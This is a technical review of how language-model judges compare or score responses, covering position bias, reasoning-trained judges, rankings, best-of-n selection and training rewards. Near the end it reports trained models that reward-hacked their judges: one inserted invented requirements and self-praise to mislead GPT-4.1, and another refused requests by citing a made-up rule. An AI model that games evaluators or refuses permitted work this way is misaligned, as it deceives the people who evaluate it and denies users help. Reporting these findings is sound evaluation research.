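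More text does not always make verdicts more stable. Feng and colleagues found that raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from low to high improved consistency, but they call the benefit minor. When several copies of Qwen3-4B debated before deciding, the share of conflicting pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy sets and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard sets. Debate among copies of Qwen3-30B reduced conflicts on the hard sets but increased them on the easy ones.

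### Analysing each response alone before comparing

Contrastive feedback puts both responses in front of the judge from the first sentence. If a confident tone sways the comparison, it can sway the feedback too. Jeong and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024, called PRePair:

1. The judge reads the instruction and response A, and writes an analysis of A.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for response B.
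3. It then sees both responses with both analyses, and names the better one.

In one case from the paper, the instruction asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response listed many applications, and the other described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo explained its comparison directly, it chose the list, praising its breadth. When it analysed the list by itself, it noted that the instruction asked for one example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner, as people had.

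The table gives percent accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial, the set in which the worse response looks better. In the third column of figures, the judge wrote the two analyses in PRePair's format but could see both responses.

| Judge | Verdict at once | Explanation first | Two analyses, both in view | Two analyses, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
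| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

Writing an ordinary explanation before the verdict lowered the accuracy of all four judges. Organising the explanation into two analyses raised accuracy by less than 2 points over answering immediately. For the weaker judges, the benefit came from hiding the other response during the analysis, which added 16.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9.4 for GPT-4o-mini. It added nothing for GPT-4o, so the method may not help today's much stronger judges much.

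On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, PRePair changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +0.7 points compared with giving a verdict immediately. At least with a weak judge, the risk of a small loss is worth taking because PRePair helps the judge reject attractive but wrong answers.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. In a separate analysis, Jeong and colleagues asked for the strengths and weaknesses of each response before the verdict. This raised pairwise accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 40.1%, whereas simply asking for an explanation had lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy to 31.7%.

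They also tried PRePair on Prometheus 2 7B, which had been trained to write contrastive feedback. In its usual pairwise format, it chose the right response in only 39.2% of the adversarial pairs. With separate analyses it reached 48.6%, which was about the same as when it scored each response alone and no better than chance. Separate analysis therefore helped this judge on adversarial pairs, although readers had much preferred contrastive feedback to separate critiques.

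PRePair takes three calls for a single pair, but a developer who compares many responses to the same instruction can reuse the analyses. Ten responses form 45 pairs but need only 10 analyses.

### Training a judge to reason

Prompting relies on the reasoning the judge already has, while reinforcement learning can change that reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues' training set contains 22,000 pairs of responses with a known winner. Of these, 17,000 were built from real users' prompts and 5,000 from maths problems. For the users' prompts, a model wrote the losing response to an altered version of the prompt, so that response answers a slightly different question. For the maths problems, the losing response has a wrong final answer.

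In training, the judge reads a pair, writes out its thoughts and gives a verdict. The reward is as simple as possible:

reward = 1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0.

The judge makes several attempts at each pair, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average. If six of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.75. The six right ones are 0.25 above it and become more likely, and the two wrong ones are 0.75 below it and become less likely. Training rewards only the verdict, so the judge's thoughts change only because some ways of thinking lead to the right verdict more often.

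A stricter version of the reward requires the judge to be right in both orders of the two responses. A judge that always chose the first response would earn the simple reward half the time but would never earn the strict one.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training with the simple reward. EvalPlanner is an earlier reasoning judge developed with the same pairs but trained on comparisons between better and worse reasoning.

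| Test | 8B judge | 70B judge | EvalPlanner 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 → 85.7 | 85.4 → 93.3 | 93.8 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 → 73.4 | 69.5 → 82.7 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 32.3 → 42.0 | 48.6 → 60.0 | 56.6 |
| PPE Preference, human choices | 56.4 → 60.3 | 65.9 → 66.3 | 65.6 |

The gains are large on the first three tests, but the 70B judge barely improved at predicting human choices. EvalPlanner scores almost as well on most tests, so much of the improvement probably comes from the pairs and from training on reasoning in general, and less from this particular reward. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose their final model, which slightly inflates the score in that row. They didn't train a judge on the same pairs to answer without thinking, so we can't tell from the gains how much the written thoughts contribute by themselves.

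The strict reward made verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. On PPE Correctness, the share of the 8B judge's verdicts that changed when the two responses swapped order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Its accuracy in a single order went from 59.2% to 58.4%.

Whitehouse and colleagues found that the trained judges learned to write their own criteria and reference answers, which Prometheus 2 expects from the user. The judges then compared the responses with the reference answers and rechecked their conclusions.

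Other teams have built judges in a similar way, including JudgeLRM and RM-R1. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds an initial step that trains the judge to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Such training doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. On SAGE's hard sets, the 7B version of JudgeLRM gave conflicting verdicts on 64.3% of pairs. That was fewer than its base model but more than M-Prometheus, which started from the same base and learned from written examples.

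### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

The *RightDiff* experiments suggest that a reward based only on the verdict can also reinforce bad arguments that happen to reach the correct verdict. Anyone who plans to read the feedback needs to know how often a correct verdict comes with a bad argument.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, measure it on pairs with a known flaw. GPT-4o expanded a correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a second version with one planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Because the researchers know the error, they can check whether the judge's explanation identifies it. Their measure of rationale quality is

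P(the explanation supports the verdict | the verdict is right).

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether each explanation named the relevant error or only restated the choice. On 245 hard pairs, the results for seven judges ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures are too uncertain to rank the judges. The 95% interval is 11% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 75% to 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures probably come from very small samples, perhaps 4 good explanations out of 9 for Gemini and 11 out of 12 for Claude. The study does show that a judge can reach the right verdict but give an explanation that misses the point, and that this isn't limited to one weak judge.

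The true figures may be somewhat higher. In a check of 120 explanations, a human annotator agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 91.7%. In every disagreement, the model rejected an explanation that the annotator accepted, mostly where the error was a missing qualification. But the check used only one annotator, who could see the model's labels. The prompt also asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, so some explanations may have come after the verdict, and a judge that reasons first could do better.

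Rationale quality is measured only on pairs the judge got right, so an inaccurate judge can still score well. Li and colleagues therefore multiply it by accuracy to estimate how often the verdict and the reason are both right. GPT-4o-mini's score falls from 75.0% to 20.3%, because it chose correctly on only about 27% of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's falls from 85.7% to 76.9%.

Jeong and colleagues found the opposite failure in most of the wrong verdicts they read. The judge wrote an accurate explanation, then chose the wrong response. A reader who checks only the letter of the chosen response misses the correct explanation.

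### What people can do with the text

For a person who reviews verdicts, the most useful part of contrastive feedback is the difference it names. A teacher can check "Response A uses nanometres, which few ten-year-olds know" in seconds by looking at response A, but "Response B is clearer and more engaging" contains nothing specific to check. Asking for quotations, as *RightDiff* does, makes specific claims like the first more likely.

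A fluent explanation may persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines explanations that language models give for denied requests, cites earlier findings that people rely too much on wrong explanations and evidence that explanations help readers less than their measured quality suggests. None of this research is specifically about pairwise judges, but it is a reason to have reviewers form their own opinion before they read the judge's.

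Someone who wants to improve a response needs feedback that works as advice. A developer could test this by following it. If the stated reason for the wavelength explanation's loss on suitability is its technical terms, the developer can replace only those terms and ask for a new verdict. If the revised version still loses for some other reason, the feedback didn't identify what decided the comparison. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* applies the same idea to denied requests and finds that a strong judge assesses explanations better when asked whether acting on them would succeed.

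Contrastive feedback can miss a flaw that both responses share, because the flaw doesn't help decide between them. For example, neither explanation of the blue sky covers why the sky isn't violet. Feedback on accuracy could be entirely correct without mentioning this omission, and it would identify nothing to fix in the winning response. A separate critique of each response is more likely to point out the omission, so a developer who plans to revise the winner may want both kinds of feedback.

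## Which protocol suits ranking, selection and training?

The protocol determines how many times a developer must call the judge, and written feedback makes each call longer. Scoring eight explanations of why the sky is blue takes 8 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56, because eight responses form 28 pairs. Each comparison also uses more tokens than a score, because its prompt contains two responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a test in which six comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini used 2.4 times as many tokens as four scores.

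Few developers need to compare every pair of responses. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey paper on language-model judges, describes two shortcuts, comparing every response with one baseline or holding a tournament. The table shows how many judge calls each method takes when every comparison is run in both orders.

| Method | n responses | 8 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
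| Score each response once | n | 8 | 100 |
| Compare every pair | n(n − 1) | 56 | 9,900 |
| Compare each with a separate baseline | 2n | 16 | 200 |
| Knockout tournament | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 198 |

A knockout tournament finds a winner but doesn't rank the other responses, and a single loss eliminates even the best one. If the best of eight responses beats any other 80% of the time, it wins all three rounds only 51% of the time (0.8³).

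A developer can also compare a sample of pairs and estimate the rest. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) treats each comparison as evidence about the gap between two responses. Suppose the comparisons put A 0.8 points above B, B 1.4 above C, and A 1.9 above C. The first two imply a gap of 2.2 between A and C, so the three can't all be exact. If all three are equally trustworthy, the best fit spreads the 0.3 discrepancy evenly, giving gaps of 0.7, 1.3 and 2.0.

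With many candidates, the method performed about as well with 2% of the comparisons as with all of them. For 100 responses, that would be about 200 calls. The same saving isn't available with eight responses, since 2% of 56 calls is about one. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) reduces the number further by estimating more accurately how uncertain each comparison is.

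### Ranking systems

A ranking of models can draw on thousands of verdicts, so it can tolerate many individual errors. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested how good such a ranking can be when the judge doesn't have the right answers. They ranked between 10 and 27 models by accuracy on each of five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write out their answers. Then gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that it judged more likely to be correct. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a second ranking.

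Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the same order. The judge's rankings had an average tau of 0.80 with the accuracy rankings, which is consistent with the "above 0.79" on the Remeli and Hardt conference slides. The judge put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four benchmarks, but 20% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where tau was 0.6.

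Remeli and Hardt also had judges mark each answer separately as correct or incorrect. On average, this worked about as well as pairwise comparison. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, tau was 0.76 for separate marking and 0.80 for pairwise comparison. With the stronger o3, it was 0.85 and 0.81.

Comparison helped most when the judge knew little about the subject. On its own, gpt-oss-20b answered 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. When it marked answers one at a time, it put 38.2% of the pairs of models in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as when it compared answers. Three of four weak judges showed this pattern. When questions are too hard to check, a developer may not know whether the judge is weak, which is a reason to prefer comparison for those questions.

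A judge can rank models on questions it can't answer. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and a ranking from these pairs alone still had a tau of 0.68. This is partly because some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat themselves, and such answers are more often wrong. In an experiment with o3 as the judge, adding repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong. The repetition made little difference when only one answer was right.

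So some of the ranking's accuracy comes from a surface trait that accompanies correct answers. A developer could train a model not to repeat itself without making its answers more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models tuned to win comparisons. In an experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, weak models climbed a ranking by sounding assertive, which suggests that such tuning would make the rankings less accurate.

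*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) tested pairwise comparison without a judge. For each test item, a program compared two systems' outputs with a reference and picked the closer one. Any fault in the resulting ranking therefore came from the comparisons themselves, not from a judge's mistakes. Overall scores such as accuracy generally gave more reliable rankings than the pairwise comparisons did.

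For example, the least accurate of nine toxic-comment classifiers, at 75.4%, came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. It always gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it narrowly beat every classifier that gave a less extreme probability, such as 0.98. The ranking counted each narrow win as much as a decisive one. A judge's slight bias toward markdown can distort a ranking in the same way.

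Ignoring the size of a win can also protect a good system's rank from a few very bad outputs. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of six text-writing systems. The damaged copy of the second-best system fell behind all six originals when ranked by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference. It stayed ahead of three of them in the Bradley–Terry ranking, because a loss counts the same however bad the output is. That leniency may suit a tool for first drafts, but a team building a medical chatbot probably wants rare disasters to count heavily.

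### Combining judges without human labels

A developer with several judges could average their verdicts, but some judges will be better than others, and finding out which normally takes human labels. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate reliability from the comparisons alone. Their method, BT-σ, adds one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. For judge k, the probability that item i beats item j is

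P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j) / σ_k)).

The strengths θ are the same for every judge, while σ_k describes how sharply judge k responds to a difference in strength. If two summaries differ in strength by 1.0, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should prefer the stronger summary with probability 0.88, and a judge with a σ of 2 should prefer it with probability 0.62.

The method first averages each judge's probabilities over the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. It then finds the strengths and the σ values that together best fit all the judges' probabilities. A judge gets a small σ and more influence if its preferences follow a single ranking, and a large σ if they contain cycles, because no set of strengths fits cycles well.

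Qian and colleagues had eight small open models compare 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles on four criteria. Averaging the win probabilities gave a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.452. A Bradley–Terry model that weighted the judges equally reached 0.494, and BT-σ, which weights them differently, reached 0.505. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting a single ranking, and the rest from weighting the judges differently.

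The best of the eight judges, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.504 on its own. The jury's advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which judge is best. Each judge's estimated reliability (1/σ) correlated at 0.72 with its agreement with people.

Its correlation with freedom from cycles was higher, at 0.90, so σ mainly measures whether a judge is consistent. A judge that always preferred the longer summary would get a small σ. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the jury shared that bias, it would remain in the final ranking. The method also needs token probabilities, which limited their jury to open models. A variant that keeps only the winner of each comparison did better on two of four criteria in a test on chat responses, where cycles were more common.

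### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses to one instruction and a judge picks the one to use, so a wrong choice can't average out as it can in a ranking.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows how misleading an overall figure can be here. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with stored quality ratings. That looks usable, but GPT-5 picked the best response only 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. The study also measured how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

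recovery = (quality of the chosen response − quality of a random one) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random one).

A judge that always finds the best response has a recovery of 100%, and one that picks at random has 0%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

The correlation looked better because some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that gives all four explanations of the blue sky about 90 and all four attempts at a hard proof about 40 will correlate well with the ratings, but it won't help choose among the four explanations. About 81% of the variation in the ratings was between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

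Ties added to the problem. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. Choosing one at random then gives an average quality of 0.74, well below the best response's 0.90.

Stronger judges did better. In a separate test on 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a recovery of 69.4%, against 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. The stored ratings only approximate quality. In a related public sample that Sood analysed, they came from GPT-5, so they may reflect a model's preferences more than people's.

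On pairs, switching to direct comparison raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response pushed up the absolute figures, but both protocols judged the same pairs. With four responses, however, a small test that compared every pair favoured scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery by scores | Recovery by comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
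| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Scoring also used at most about half as many tokens as comparison. But the comparisons took six calls for six pairs, so each pair appeared in only one order, and position bias could have affected the result. With only 40 prompts, the 11-point gap may well be due to chance. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main test, so the two tests must differ in more than the protocol. Because the result reversed, developers have reason to test selection with the number of responses they will actually use.

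*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports better results for comparison. It runs a knockout tournament among eight responses, and in each match several judges vote, each on a separate aspect. The method beat three alternatives in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject area. One alternative used the same aspects but approved or rejected each response separately, so this was a fairly direct test of the protocols. However, the test favored comparison, because yes-or-no approval is the coarsest possible scale and several of the eight responses may get the same number of approvals.

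Developers can make scores more useful for selection without pairwise comparison by averaging several scores for each response. In a pilot with 500 prompts, averaging five GPT-5 scores per response reduced ties for the top score from 99% to 29% of prompts and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring each response once, then repeating the scoring only when the top two responses were close, gave nearly the same accuracy (51.0%) with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

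### Using verdicts to train a model

In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes several responses to each instruction, and the judge's verdicts become rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used eight responses per instruction. A scoring judge needs eight calls to grade them. The pairwise judge compared each response with the other seven, and the reward was the share that it beat. Training with the pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with the scoring judge on the same hardware.

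Giving each response a reward relative to the whole group requires many comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, needs only one comparison per pair, or two calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

The extra calls can also pay for themselves if each comparison carries more information. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges evaluated six responses to each of 300 situations. The two judges' assessments had a correlation of 0.71 when they compared responses and 0.36 when they scored specific qualities separately. If one call has reliability r, the average of k calls has reliability

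kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reaching 0.8 would therefore take about seven scores per response but only 1.6 comparisons. For general quality, separate scores had correlations of 0.59 to 0.78, so three or fewer per response would be enough. Comparison may therefore be worthwhile for subtle qualities but wasteful for obvious ones.

A reward also has to remain reliable when a model is trained to maximise it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* tests this with gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trains Qwen3-8B to reproduce its pairwise verdicts. The trained judge matched them 94.8% of the time when it reasoned first and 90.0% when it answered immediately.

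This seemingly small difference had large effects when the researchers used each judge to train Llama 3.1 8B. With the judge that answered at once, the model showed severe reward hacking, meaning it earned high rewards without doing well by the standard the rewards were meant to represent. With the reasoning judge, the model earned high rewards and also did well according to gpt-oss-120b.

It then scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline. These scores were close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of o3, a far stronger model.

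Its responses were not nearly that good. The model had learned to add text aimed at the judge, including invented requirements that its response met and praise for that response. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and favour the response that met them. This trick works especially well in pairwise comparison because the invented requirements also count against the other response.

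Scoring each response alone did not stop a trained model from exploiting the judge. A model trained with a scoring judge learned to refuse the user's request, cite an invented rule against it and declare the refusal correct. It scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on hard prompts. The scoring judge was a smaller model, so the gap between the two trained models can't be attributed to the protocol.

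A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence that training has improved a model. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training and used a different prompt, yet the same kind of text misled it. Better criteria didn't solve the problem either. A 14B scoring judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often when given rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, but the models trained on its scores still exploited it. People reading a sample of the responses would have noticed the trick at once, and tasks with checkable answers would also have exposed it. Stronger judges than GPT-4.1 might resist such text, at least until a model is trained against them.

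### Hybrids of the two protocols

Zangooei and colleagues trained the most developed hybrid, a small judge, on both single responses and pairs of near-identical responses that deserve opposite labels. When the criterion is accuracy, a pair might consist of the rainbow explanation with its error about blue light and a copy with the error corrected to violet.

Before a pair enters the training data, a second model compares the two versions in both orders and must pick the expected one both times. This check catches rewrites that failed to change the label. The responses in Prometheus 2's training data had no such check. After training, the judge reads one response, writes its reasons and decides whether the response meets the criterion.

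Training on pairs alone gave an average F1 score of 75.9 over six criteria, compared with 74.5 for the untrained model and 90.4 for joint training. The judge therefore still needed training in the format it would use. Merging a copy of the model trained on scoring with a copy trained on pairs, as Kim and colleagues did for Prometheus 2, gave 86.6.

Kim and colleagues had found merging better than joint training, and Zangooei and colleagues offer an explanation for the different result. Consider a single weight in the model. Let θ_s be its best value for scoring and θ_p its best value for comparing. Let h_s and h_p measure how quickly errors on each task grow as the weight moves away from that value, and let w be the share of scoring examples in the data. Joint training then settles at about

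θ_joint = (w h_s θ_s + (1 − w) h_p θ_p) / (w h_s + (1 − w) h_p).

If a weight's best value is 0.30 for scoring and 0.50 for comparing, and w is 0.5, joint training gives 0.40 when both tasks are equally sensitive to that weight, the same as an even merge. If comparing is only a tenth as sensitive, joint training gives 0.32, which barely changes the scoring judge. Merging still gives 0.40 because it moves every weight by the same fraction.

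The theory allows merging to win when the two copies make unrelated errors, which partly cancel. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that this happened in Prometheus 2 because its two copies learned from separate data. This explanation doesn't quite fit, because Kim and colleagues built their pairs from the same responses they used for scoring. A more likely explanation is that their paired responses varied in many ways at once, while the new pairs isolate the criterion.

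Unlike pairwise comparison, the trained hybrid needs only one call per response, has no position bias, and can reject a response even when there is no better one. Its training pairs also make it clearer which feature led to the label.

The yes-or-no judge has the main weakness of a coarse scale, which is that it can't rank two responses that both meet the criterion. It also has a separate set of trained weights for each criterion, so a user can't simply type in a new one. This small judge averaged 90.4, compared with 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it had learned each dataset's labelling habits, while Gemini had no training examples.

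Sood proposes a hybrid that works the other way round. The judge scores responses separately, and a formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that one response is better:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B))).

A small set of trusted labels determines β. In Sood's data, with scores from 0 to 1, β was 4.26, so a response that scores 0.1 higher than another has a 60% chance of being better. Averaging these probabilities over many prompts gives a win rate between two models. The method keeps the low cost of scoring, avoids position bias and no longer treats the judge's scale as an exact measure of quality. But two equal scores still give 50%, even if one response is better, and 23 of the 49 same-prompt comparisons in Sood's data were ties.

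A developer could recover some of those differences by scoring every response and then comparing only those with the highest scores. If three of eight explanations tie for first place, comparing them in both orders takes 6 more calls, for a total of 14, instead of the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. However, a good response that gets a low score is never compared, and the remaining comparisons are between close responses, where position and tone are most likely to sway the verdict.
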